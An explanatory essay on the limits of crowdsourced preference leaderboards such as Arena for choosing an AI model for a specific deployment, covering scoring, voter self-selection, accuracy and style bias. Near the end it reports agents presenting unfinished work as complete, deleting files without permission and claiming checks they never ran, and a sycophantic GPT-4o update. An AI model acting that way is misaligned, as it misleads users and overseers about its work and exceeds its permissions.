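# Limits of crowdsourced preference as a measure of an AI model's fitness for a specific use

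## What do crowd preference scores measure, and what does fitness for a use case mean?

Crowdsourced preference ranking compares AI models using volunteers' votes. Each volunteer reads two models' answers to the same question and votes for the better one. A website pools the votes, which together are called the crowd preference, and fits a statistical model to them. It then publishes a table that gives each AI model a single number, its crowd score. Most of the ranked models are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The largest such site is Arena, which was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena before January 2026.

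An organisation usually chooses a model for a specific use, such as drafting replies to customers or extracting dates from contracts, rather than for general quality. Each such use is a deployment, with its own users, inputs, rules and costs. Whether the crowd's favourite is right for a deployment depends on what goes into the crowd score, which is easiest to see by following a single vote.

### What happens to one vote

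A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can vote immediately or keep chatting until one model seems better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a research paper on the platform, describes four possible votes: A is better, B is better, "tie" and "both are bad". After the vote, the site reveals the models' names. It then draws new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page last updated in November 2026.

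Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they thought it too hard to hold so many different people to one grading scheme, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like more. As a result, each voter applies their own idea of "better". The instruction in Arena's *How It Works* is to "decide which answer best fits your needs", meaning the voter's own needs.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the official ranking counts only votes cast before the voter knew which models they were reading. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further filters from 2025. The company thins out very common prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and drops conversations where the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%). It also discards votes from people who appear to vote arbitrarily. The software then gives less weight to battles between models that appear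 often, so that a new model with few votes gets a fair comparison. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the public list.

### How Arena grew

The site began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena*, the launch post (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), reported 4,700 votes from the first week, covering nine models that anyone could download. By January 2024, some 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes, and leading developers already cited the ranking widely, according to Chiang and colleagues. The founders formed a company in 2025, and Arena says it has raised 250 million dollars in venture funding.

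Arena has had more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, and has 10 million monthly visitors, according to the latest overall figures in *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post by its chief executive, Angelopoulos. The $100M is annualised revenue from evaluations that Arena sells to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. The headline of The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) is only a slight exaggeration.

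Arena now runs separate lists for text, web development, search, images, video and other kinds of work. The text list of 22 November 2026 covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with a score of 1,527. Arena presents the list partly as a buyer's guide, showing prices and typical costs per task next to the scores and labelling one cheaper model "Daily Driver". But the question at the top of the page is only which model is best at everyday chat.

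### From votes to scores

Turning millions of separate votes into one number per model takes a formula. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives every competitor a single strength. Write s(A) and s(B) for the strengths of models A and B. The predicted chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Only the difference between strengths matters, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing. The software searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood.

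Until December 2023 the site used Elo ratings, the system from chess, which update after every game and give recent games more weight. This suits players who improve over time. The site then switched to calculating scores from all the votes at once, regardless of their order. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that then ran the site, explains that the team could do this because it had the full history of votes and most models do not change from one week to the next. The new method produced steadier scores and better estimates of their uncertainty. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

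With the switch, LMSYS also stopped treating GPT-4 as one model and scored its March and June 2023 versions separately, at 1,201 and 1,152. Users might have preferred the older version. But the team also considered that visitors' prompts or voting habits had shifted over the summer, or that the older version had never faced the newer competitors. A crowd score depends on both the model and the people voting, and the team could not tell from the votes alone which had changed.

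For publication, Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, a change it calls "purely cosmetic", to put them in the range familiar from chess. The published scale works in powers of ten, so the conversion from a gap in score to a chance of winning is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A 60-point lead gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.15)), or about 59%. Because ties count as half, that 59% could come from 49% wins, 20% ties and 31% losses. The formula gives the following results for the text list of November 2026.

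| Model compared with Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) | Score | Gap | Expected share of votes for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, second on the list | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Muse Spark 1.2, fifteenth | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1,466 | 61 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

These shares are smaller than most readers would expect from a ranking. The model in fifteenth place should still win 45 of every 100 votes against the leader. Each score also has a margin of error, which matters a good deal for gaps as small as the one in the top row.

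Giving each model a single strength is a strong assumption, because it implies that odds multiply along a chain: if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A should beat C by four to one. The win rates that Chiang and colleagues published allow a rough check. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its battles with an older GPT-4, which won 80% of its battles with Mistral 7B, a small open model. Multiplying the odds predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would win 89% of its battles with Mistral 7B, and it won 90%. The prediction is less accurate for a chain through Mistral Medium to Llama 2 70B, with 83% predicted and 76% observed, though one pairing in that chain had only 45 battles. The formula seems to predict this crowd's average preferences reasonably well.

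### Fitness for use, and how it can part from the crowd score

Fitness for use is how well a model meets a deployment's criterion on that deployment's inputs, within its limits on cost, speed and risk. The criterion is the deployment's rule for deciding whether an answer or a finished task is good. A model that breaks any of the limits is ruled out, however good its answers are. This can happen even to models near the top of the public list. Arena gives a median cost of 5 cents per task for Gemini 4 Carbon and 46 cents for Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 25 points lower.

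A hypothetical insurer must choose a model to answer policyholders' questions from the text of their policies. Model A leads model B by 60 points on the public list, so by the formula A should take about 59% of the crowd's votes against B. The insurer needs answers that match the policy, and an acknowledgment when the policy doesn't answer the question. A fluent guess about whether the policy covers a burst pipe is worse for the insurer than no answer.

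Apart from those limits, both quantities are averages, and it helps to write them side by side:

Crowd preference for A over B = the average of v(x, A, B) over the crowd's voters and the crowd's prompts

Fitness of A = the average of w(x) · g(x, A) over the deployment's users and the deployment's inputs

Here x is a prompt, and v is the vote: 1 for A, ½ for a tie, 0 for B. In the second line, g is the value of A's answer under the deployment's criterion, and w is the weight of that case, which is larger when more is at stake. The insurer calculates the second average for A and for B and compares them. Its result can differ from the crowd's because the two evaluations may use different people, prompts, criteria or ways of averaging.

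Arena's voters are people who choose to visit the site, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. The insurer's users are its policyholders, many of whom have never compared two chatbots and don't want to. If the two groups like different things in an answer, their average preferences will differ even on identical questions.

**Prompts.** Two models can be almost level on one kind of question and far apart on another. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a third model grade the answers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 53% of the comparisons on film recommendations and 97% on programming games in Python, which correspond to gaps of roughly 23 and nearly 600 points on Arena's scale. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate, but the difference between topics is too large to be noise. An overall score combines these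 gaps, weighted by how often visitors ask each kind of question. According to LMArena, the company has also published rankings by occupation since November 2025, including one for legal and government questions. The prompts behind that ranking are somewhat closer to the insurer's, but the voters and their idea of "better" are unchanged.

A vote records which answer a person preferred. The insurer wants to know whether the answer agrees with a document. That question has a right answer, but the voter may have had no means of checking it. Votes can also reflect qualities that the insurer cares little about. When Arena adjusted its scores for the length and formatting of answers, some models dropped below most of the leading ones and others rose substantially. Early rating code also gave "both are bad" the same half point as a tie, according to an excerpt posted in ehalit's *Human level representation*,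 a user's discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Under that rule, two useless answers and two excellent ones have the same effect on the scores. Even without that rule, a crowd score is relative, so it cannot show whether the better of the insurer's two candidates is good enough to put in front of customers.

The crowd's average counts a narrow preference as much as an overwhelming one, and a vote about a limerick as much as a vote about a drug dose. Arena's reweighting corrects for how often each model appears, not for how much each question matters. For the insurer, some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose policyholders shared the crowd's tastes exactly, so that in a hundred questions they preferred A's answer 59 times and B's 41 times. A would then lead by 18 slightly better answers. If A falsely promises cover once more than B in the same hundred questions,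 and the insurer considers that mistake more than 18 times as bad as a slightly worse answer, B is the fitter model.

The two averages can agree. For a general chat service whose customers resemble Arena's visitors, and which aims to give answers they like, the crowd score comes close to measuring fitness directly. It is a much less direct measure for the insurer. Chiang and colleagues, who founded the platform, warned in 2024 that their data might not reflect production settings or specialised fields. Willison's *25 posts tagged “chatbot-arena”* quotes a Meta speaker from 2025 who thought such rankings lean towards uses unlike those of ordinary people in Meta's product, and who said the company had begun to base its models on its own main uses instead.

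The causes of disagreement also need different fixes. An analyst who knows something about the voters and their questions can give more weight to the votes that resemble the insurer's case. But the votes don't record whether an answer matched the policy, so the insurer will have to collect that information.

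## Who votes, and on what questions?

Arena's voters choose to visit a website for comparing chatbots and then, after reading two answers, choose to vote. Statisticians call this self-selection, and it is a concern because people who take part may differ from people who don't.

### From visitor to voter

Most visitors never vote. In early 2024 LMSYS said the site had had over a million visitors, so its roughly 90,000 voters were fewer than one in ten. This was partly because the site also offered a plain chat mode that required no vote. The proportion still seems low, since Arena's totals from June 2026 work out at about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. People probably vote partly out of curiosity about the models' hidden names, a curiosity that a policyholder with a leaking ceiling is unlikely to share.

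Voters also differ greatly in how often they vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed Arena's public log of about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The log contains 491,867 scrambled identifiers based on voters' network addresses. These correspond only roughly to people, since one person can vote from two addresses and a whole office can share one. About 1.26 million of the votes were between models whose versions never changed. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of those votes, or between 55 and 70 each, compared with two or three for everyone else. The 6% of identifiers that were active for a month or more cast 29%. A crowd score averages over votes, so one frequent voter can count for as much as a couple of dozen occasional ones.

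Within the same month, people who had already voted ten times or more were 2.6 percentage points more likely to choose "both are bad". First-time voters also became harsher. In August 2024, they were 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than first-time voters judging the same two models in May 2023. But when voters did pick a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January. The ranking stays roughly the same if voters become harsher on every model, but it changes if new voters favour particular models. The votes alone can't show whether people who didn't vote would have had different preferences.

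Much less is known about who the voters are. The log records the language of each prompt, the time of the vote and the length of the answers, but not the voter's age, job or country. The founders described the voters as mostly hobbyists and researchers, but this was an informed guess, and LMSYS reported no survey in the 2024 paper to support it.

The same paper does break conversations down by language. As of January 2024, 77% were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. Arena has since collected more than 300 times as many votes, so those shares may not describe its current data.

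### What voters ask about

The prompts are better evidence of who votes. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a public release of 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, collected between April and July 2025. They had a language model briefly describe each prompt's topic, grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters, and then combined the clusters into broader categories, correcting some of the groupings by hand. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. Jung and colleagues infer that software developers and people who work with AI are overrepresented among the voters. This seems likely, although a prompt's topic is only indirect evidence of the voter's job, since people also ask about things outside their work.

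LMSYS had reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2024. It found 600 clusters of prompts, the largest holding only 1% of the total, and took this as a sign of diversity. The two results are compatible, because programming prompts can be common overall while being spread across many small clusters. LMSYS's clusters included Python games, basic Python, database queries and multi-threading in C++, each with 0.2% or 0.3% of the prompts. In a conference slide from the same year, LMSYS classed 280,000 of 1.5 million votes, or 19%, as coding. The two figures don't show growth from 19% to 30%, because the later category also includes questions about AI.

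Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts in the 2025 release that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there". Voters chose a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% across the whole release. Jung and colleagues suspect that many of the votes on greetings were arbitrary. Some voters may have had a real preference for the warmer greeting, but that would not help the insurer much.

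Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a puzzle people share because earlier models often got it wrong. Jung and colleagues warn that such repetition can distort rankings. I expect the effect on the overall score to be small, because the greetings make up less than 1% of the votes and the puzzle about 0.15%, and Arena thins out very common prompts before it calculates scores. These prompts matter more as evidence that at least some people visit to test the models, with no task of their own to finish.

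Nearly a third of the votes in this release concern work that the insurer's assistant will never do. This matters because model rankings differ by topic.

### Why more votes do not cure selection

The text list alone has more than nine million votes, which is enough to average out random differences between voters but not the bias that arises when certain kinds of people are more likely to take part. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows exactly how much error this bias causes.

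Take a population in which each person would prefer either model A or model B. Let G be 1 for a person who prefers A and 0 for one who prefers B, and let R be 1 for a person who votes and 0 for one who doesn't. The share of the population that votes, f, is the average of R. The crowd's support for A is the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the whole population's support for A, which is the average of G, leaves

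error = covariance of R and G / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R, which is always 0 or 1, is √(f(1−f)). Substituting this in and tidying up gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and preferring A, and σ is the standard deviation of preferences in the population. The middle term measures how much of the population is missing and falls to zero only when everyone votes. The formula is algebra and doesn't assume random sampling, so it holds for any group of participants.

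Suppose the population is 100 million people, split evenly between A and B, and a million of them vote. Then f is 1%, the middle term is √99, or about 9.95, and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, which most researchers would dismiss as no correlation, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The vote would then show about 52.5% support for A when the true figure is 50%.

A random sample with a typical error that large would need only about 400 people. In general, the equivalent random sample is roughly

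f/(1−f) × 1/ρ²

which here is 1/99 × 40,000, or 404. The other 999,600 votes have added almost nothing except confidence. The usual margin of error for a million votes is a tenth of a point either way, so the true figure lies about 25 margins away from the reported one. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

The correlation is easier to judge as a difference in turnout. In this example, 10.5 of every 1,000 people who prefer A vote, compared with 9.5 of every 1,000 who prefer B. A site for comparing chatbots could easily attract people that unevenly. If Arena doubled its number of voters but attracted both groups in the same proportions, the result would still be 52.5%, with a smaller margin of error.

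On Arena's scale, 52.5% corresponds to a gap of about 17 points. That is more than twice the gap between the top two models on the November 2026 text list, and half the gap between the first and the fifteenth. This doesn't mean that Arena's scores are wrong by 17 points, because ρ for Arena is unknown and will be different for every pair of models. Nobody can calculate it from the votes, because the log has no non-voters to compare the voters with. Meng took his value of 0.005 from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, where he could compare the respondents' stated support for Donald Trump with the actual result, but Arena has no equivalent result to check its votes against.

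### The vaccine surveys

COVID-19 vaccination was another rare chance to check large surveys against the truth, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

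| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it reached people | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 4 points |

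The largest survey of vaccine uptake was the least accurate, estimating 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). In April, its quarter of a million weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Its organisers took care over who was included, and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home.

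Both of the larger surveys invited randomly chosen people, but they had problems with who was on the list and who replied. Arena has no list and sends no invitations, so it has even less control over who takes part.

The standard remedy is to weight the responses so that people from underrepresented groups count more. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Weighting by group assumes that the people in a group who answer are like those who don't, which evidently wasn't true for vaccination.

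Surveys outside the United States also overestimated vaccination. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the Indian version of the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination rates by an average of 37 points, so 25,000 weekly responses were typically about as informative as two from a random sample. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most of the statistically significant errors were overestimates.

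Preferences between chatbots may be less correlated with participation than vaccination was. People who are conscientious about health may well be more likely both to get vaccinated and to answer a health survey, and I can't think of an equally strong link for a typical pair of models. The vaccine surveys show how large the error can become, but they don't provide an estimate of Arena's error.

Yang and colleagues also found that the same biased surveys were better at measuring changes over time, and differences between men and women, than at measuring overall uptake. If a survey is 15 points too high two weeks in a row, subtracting one week's figure from the other removes the error. By the same reasoning, Arena's crowd may be a better guide to whether a developer's new model improves on its previous one, which probably has a similar style, than to whether the public would prefer the new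 model to a rival's. Rankings from biased surveys can still be wrong. In March 2021 the Facebook survey's ordering of US states by uptake had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's, where 1 would be a perfect match, although this had improved to 0.78 by May.

### Which population?

Meng's identity assumes that the participants are part of the population of interest. For Arena and "everyone who might use a chatbot", that is close enough to true. For Arena and the insurer's policyholders it isn't, because few of the voters hold one of its policies. The insurer's problem has two parts:

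crowd − policyholders = (crowd − public) + (public − policyholders)

The identity covers only the first bracket. If everyone in the country voted on Arena, the first bracket would be zero, but the second would remain.

A better sample can shrink only the first bracket. HUMAINE, a ranking built by the company Prolific, is the largest attempt so far to do this with a recruited crowd. Prolific sells access to paid research participants, which is the remedy the study recommends. It has published the data, so others can check the results.

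*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a study in which Prolific recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain and paid them £9 an hour. Prolific filled quotas for 22 groups, or strata: three age bands in each country, four ethnic groups in each, and supporters of three American and five British political affiliations. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. They had to send at least three messages before picking a winner or a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. The study covered 28 models and collected about 24,000 comparisons, close to one per participant, so a few enthusiasts could not dominate the results as they can on Arena.

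The statistical model extends Bradley–Terry. Each AI model has a baseline strength, plus a small bonus or penalty for each age band, ethnic group and political group. The software estimates these together so that it can separate the effect of being young from the effect of being a Democrat when many participants are both. It then averages the bonuses and penalties, weighted by each group's share in the census, to get a score for the public.

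Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The order of the others depended on who was judging, and mostly on their age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

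How much this matters depends on the decision. In Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025), a post announcing the first results, Prolific acknowledged that the differences between groups were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Ranks also exaggerate differences between closely matched models, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. An organisation that planned to take the top model could have ignored the age groups, but one that had ruled out Gemini on cost and was choosing among the next few would have needed to consider them.

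Recruiting different people also changed the questions. The most common subjects in HUMAINE were health (12.9% of conversations), sport (8.8%), technology (8.1%) and cooking (7.6%), and only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical help. This is very different from the crowd that devotes 30% of its prompts to programming and AI, although the categories don't match those of Jung and colleagues, and Prolific had told participants to pick something relevant to their own lives. A site that lets voters write their own prompts can't choose its voters and its questions independently.

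HUMAINE's participants still chose to join Prolific, and people who do paid online studies may differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. Household Pulse had the same weakness, and census weights don't remove it. Petrova and colleagues list further limits, including that the study covered only two countries and set no quotas for gender, education or income.

Suppose that 56% of people under 55 prefer model A to model B, but only 46% of people 55 or over do. If 35% of adults nationally are 55 or over, A wins a representative national vote with 52.5%. If 70% of an insurer's policyholders are 55 or over, A loses among them with 49%. The national vote would pick the wrong model for these policyholders because of age alone, before accounting for any difference in the questions they ask, such as those about burst pipes.

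Unlike Arena, the insurer has a list of its own users. If it asked 400 policyholders chosen at random and all of them answered, its estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 points and no selection error. In practice, many would ignore the request. Yang and colleagues also examined an Indian telephone survey that used random sampling. Its 2,700 weekly responses typically gave an estimate about as accurate as one from nine randomly chosen people who all answered, probably because of the people who didn't answer the survey.

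## What does a vote record, and what does it miss?

Even with a perfect random sample of policyholders, the insurer would learn only which of two answers they preferred, and a preference can reflect three things. Liking means the voter found the answer clear, friendly or pleasant to read. Correctness means the answer agrees with the facts, or here with the policy. Benefit means the answer improves the voter's situation: a burst pipe gets fixed, or the policyholder stops counting on cover that doesn't exist. Voters know what they like, but they have to check whether an answer is correct, and the benefit usually comes after the vote. A policyholder who is wrongly told that damage is covered may vote for that answer and find out months later that it isn't.

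### How often voters pick the correct answer

Mathematics is a good subject for testing voters because many problems have one right answer. Jung and colleagues started with 8,035 prompts tagged as mathematics in the 2025 release of Arena votes. They used GPT-5.2 to select the problems with a definite, checkable answer, which left 2,773. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then served as LLM judges (language models that grade other models' answers). The two judges agreed on 2,143 problems, which became the final sample.

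Both answers were correct in 67% of these cases, and only one was correct in 23%. When only one was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. They tended to choose the wrong answer on complicated formulas and precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. Questions about deductibles and partial payouts look similar to these.

The 74% is approximate. Jung and colleagues dropped 630 problems on which the judges disagreed, and voters may well have found those harder too, so the true figure could be lower. It could also be higher, because two judges can make the same mistake and mark a correct voter wrong.

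When both answers were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. They may have had good reason, since one correct explanation can be clearer than another. Across the whole release, 72.5% of battles had a winner, so voters seem to notice when two answers are equally right. Jung and colleagues tagged the answers for six styles of explanation and found that pairs with a winner shared fewer styles than random pairs did. But no single style dominated, since 50% of the winning answers were concise and 48% were elaborate.

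Voters' 74% success rate at picking the correct answer applies only when one model is right and the other is wrong. Suppose model A answers 100 questions correctly and model B gets 10 of them wrong. On those 10, A wins about 7.4 votes and B gets the other 2.6. On the remaining 90, both models are correct, so voters go by style. If they prefer B's style just 53% of the time, B gets another 47.7 votes and wins by 50.3 to 49.7, because the slight preference for its style outweighs its ten errors.

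### Comparing the crowd with experts

The main evidence in the crowd's favour comes from the platform's founders, LMSYS. For their 2024 paper, they randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley, whom the paper calls experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

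| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Crowd agreed with expert 1 | Crowd agreed with expert 2 | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. It attributed the experts' disagreements with each other mostly to questions without a right answer, and the crowd's lower agreement mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

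The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponent in both pairings. Against Llama, it won 81.2% of the crowd's votes and 89.4% of the first expert's. Two raters who chose GPT-4 Turbo at those rates, regardless of the answers' content, would agree about 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75% of the time if neither ever chose a tie. The crowd and the first expert actually agreed 72.8% of the time. The exact baseline depends on how LMSYS counted ties, and the other comparisons with the crowd come out better. Still, most of the agreement could come from everyone noticing that one model was generally better.

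The win rates are more informative. The crowd and both experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo in both pairings, but the experts preferred it by more. On Arena's scale, its lead over Llama is about 250 points by the crowd's votes and 330 to 370 by the experts'. The crowd picked the better model but underestimated its lead. That error does little harm when the models are this far apart, but it matters more near the top of the November 2026 list, where the gaps are small.

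*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger analysis, covering 128,317 English-language battles from 2024 and 2025. An LLM judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how strongly accuracy, length and formatting each affect the vote. When the two accuracy scores differed, the answer with the higher score won 58% of the time.

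Accuracy had the largest effect, but mainly because voters reject bad answers. With everything else equal, a typical voter prefers an answer scored 7 for accuracy to one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but prefers a perfect 10 to a 7 in only 57%. Making an answer longer by one standard deviation raises its chance of winning to 60%. Under its instructions, the judge could give a 6 or 7 to an answer with a minor error or an unsupported claim. The insurer would worry most about the sort of answer that explains the policy well but invents one exclusion, and such an answer might score in that range.

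Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. This figure is less reliable, because their main model assumes that no one prefers inaccurate answers and because the judge makes mistakes. A second judge put answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high) as the first 81% of the time.

### Taking style out of the score

Since length and formatting sway voters, Arena tries to subtract their effect. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method, known as style control, which adds extra terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

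1. For each answer, the software counts the tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold passages and lists.
2. It turns each count into a relative difference between the two answers. For length, this is z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. The software then rescales the differences so that the four features are comparable.
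3. It adds each difference to the formula with a coefficient, γ, for how much that feature matters. With length alone, the formula becomes P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) + γz))).
4. It estimates the strengths and the coefficients together, choosing the values that best fit all the votes. A model's answers vary in length from one battle to the next, which helps the software separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. The strength, s, is what remains.

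Length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, one unit of the rescaled length difference gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning, equivalent to about 43 points on Arena's scale. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

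The regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of good qualities that come with it. As LMSYS points out, working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Style control attributes some of that improvement to length, so a model that carefully writes out its reasoning may score lower than it deserves. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the two effects.

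The style adjustment also misses any feature of style that nobody has added to the formula. Arena later added emoji and tone, after noticing that newer models had become more emotionally expressive. Answers with a "very positive" tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In the adjusted ranking, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. One set of coefficients also doesn't suit every use. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently in its search rankings, and it went back to the ordinary formula there while it investigated. In May 2026, it applied the same technique to two biases in a new kind of battle that begins partway through an ordinary chat. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models made by the same company as the one they had just been using.

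For the insurer, the larger problem is that style control doesn't account for errors. A correct answer and a confidently wrong one get the same adjustment if they have the same length and format. And if policyholders find longer answers more useful, the insurer may not want to remove the effect of length. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, so a buyer can see how much it changes a model's ranking.

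Since July 2026, Arena has also measured accuracy more directly. Its software extracts factual claims from a sample of answers, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle". An optional ranking combines these results with the votes, giving factuality a 25% weight. After labelling more than two million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality and preference scores. As the weight on factuality rises, GPT and Grok models hold steady or gain, Claude and Gemini models hold steady or lose, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 drops sharply.

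The correlation is weak partly because a model can avoid false claims by saying very little, which voters dislike. Arena never penalises a model on factuality for making no claims, so the new ranking is probably a better guide than style control for an insurer that would rather have no answer than a guess. But the agents check claims they can verify on the web, and the insurer needs answers that agree with one particular policy. Legal and government questions had the lowest accuracy of any field Arena examined. Arena's help page *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* also warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not always match what people find most useful.

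### What one short comparison cannot show

The conversations in LMSYS's 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns, so a typical voter asked one question and read two answers before voting. An exchange that short leaves out several things that matter to a deployment.

A voter sees one answer from each model, but the same model can answer the same question differently the next time. Fradkin and colleagues had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each and estimated how much an average voter would like each answer. These estimates varied about as much across a model's repeated answers to one prompt as the model's advantage varied from one prompt to another. Thousands of votes can measure a model's average quality well, but the crowd score doesn't show how much the model's answers vary around that average. The insurer would have a problem if two neighbours with identical policies got different answers,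 even if both liked what they read.

Long tasks are harder still to judge from the finished product. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out work in many steps. Its sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls. Instead of pairwise votes, the ranking used signals such as whether users approved the result, whether they complained, and whether the agent fixed a mistake when they pointed it out. Agents sometimes presented unfinished work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". In October 2026, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and reported that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. Someone comparing two finished documents could easily prefer the one with the invented checks.

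The insurer will also give its assistant rules, such as never promising cover and passing the customer to a person if anyone is hurt. Arena's visitors write their own prompts and don't know about these rules. An assistant that followed the rules would often give a less satisfying answer and might lose votes for it.

Visitors don't pay for the answers, so their votes are a poor measure of value for money. List prices can also be misleading. When Arena calculated the actual cost of agent sessions, some models with lower list prices cost more because they took more steps or users needed more turns to get what they wanted.

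Finally, only the person who asked the question votes on the answer. If an answer helps a policyholder exaggerate an insurance claim, the other policyholders who pay for it have no vote. LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that its study focused on helpfulness and overlooked safety. Asking voters about safety directly may not help much. HUMAINE's participants called a tie 65% of the time when asked about trust and safety, probably because ordinary conversations give people little evidence to judge by.

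### When people like what doesn't help them

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

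OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of ChatGPT users, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. The results were good, as were those of most automated tests. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

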